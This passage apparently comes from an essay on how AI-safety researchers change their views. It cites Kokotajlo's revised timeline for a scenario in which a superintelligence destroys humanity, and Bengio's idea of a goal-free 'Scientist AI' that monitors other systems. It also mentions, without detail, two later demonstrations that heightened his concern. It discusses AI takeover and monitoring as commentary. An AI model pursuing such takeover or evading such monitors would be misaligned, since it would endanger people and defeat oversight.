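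Most of these changes came from argument or reflection, probably because a single event, such as a break-in, can reveal danger, while evidence of safety builds up over many uneventful days and nobody remembers which one changed his mind. Social pressure may also hide some changes of mind. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure the problem would solve itself, and whose colleagues told him to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 per cent. This is one anecdote, and the colleagues had a point, but he had just told them that their main worry was much smaller than they thought.

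Newspapers do report when people known for their alarm about AI become less worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published a scenario in April 2025 in which a superintelligence destroys humanity. When he later decided that automated AI research would take longer to arrive than he had thought, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

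In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", which he credited to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. He had become confident that people can build what he calls a Scientist AI, which makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own, and can use it to monitor other systems. This argument persuaded him that the problem could be solved in "a reasonable number of years". By the autumn, two demonstrations, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, had persuaded him that there might not be enough time. He was asking companies to stop, though he had not given up on a technical solution.
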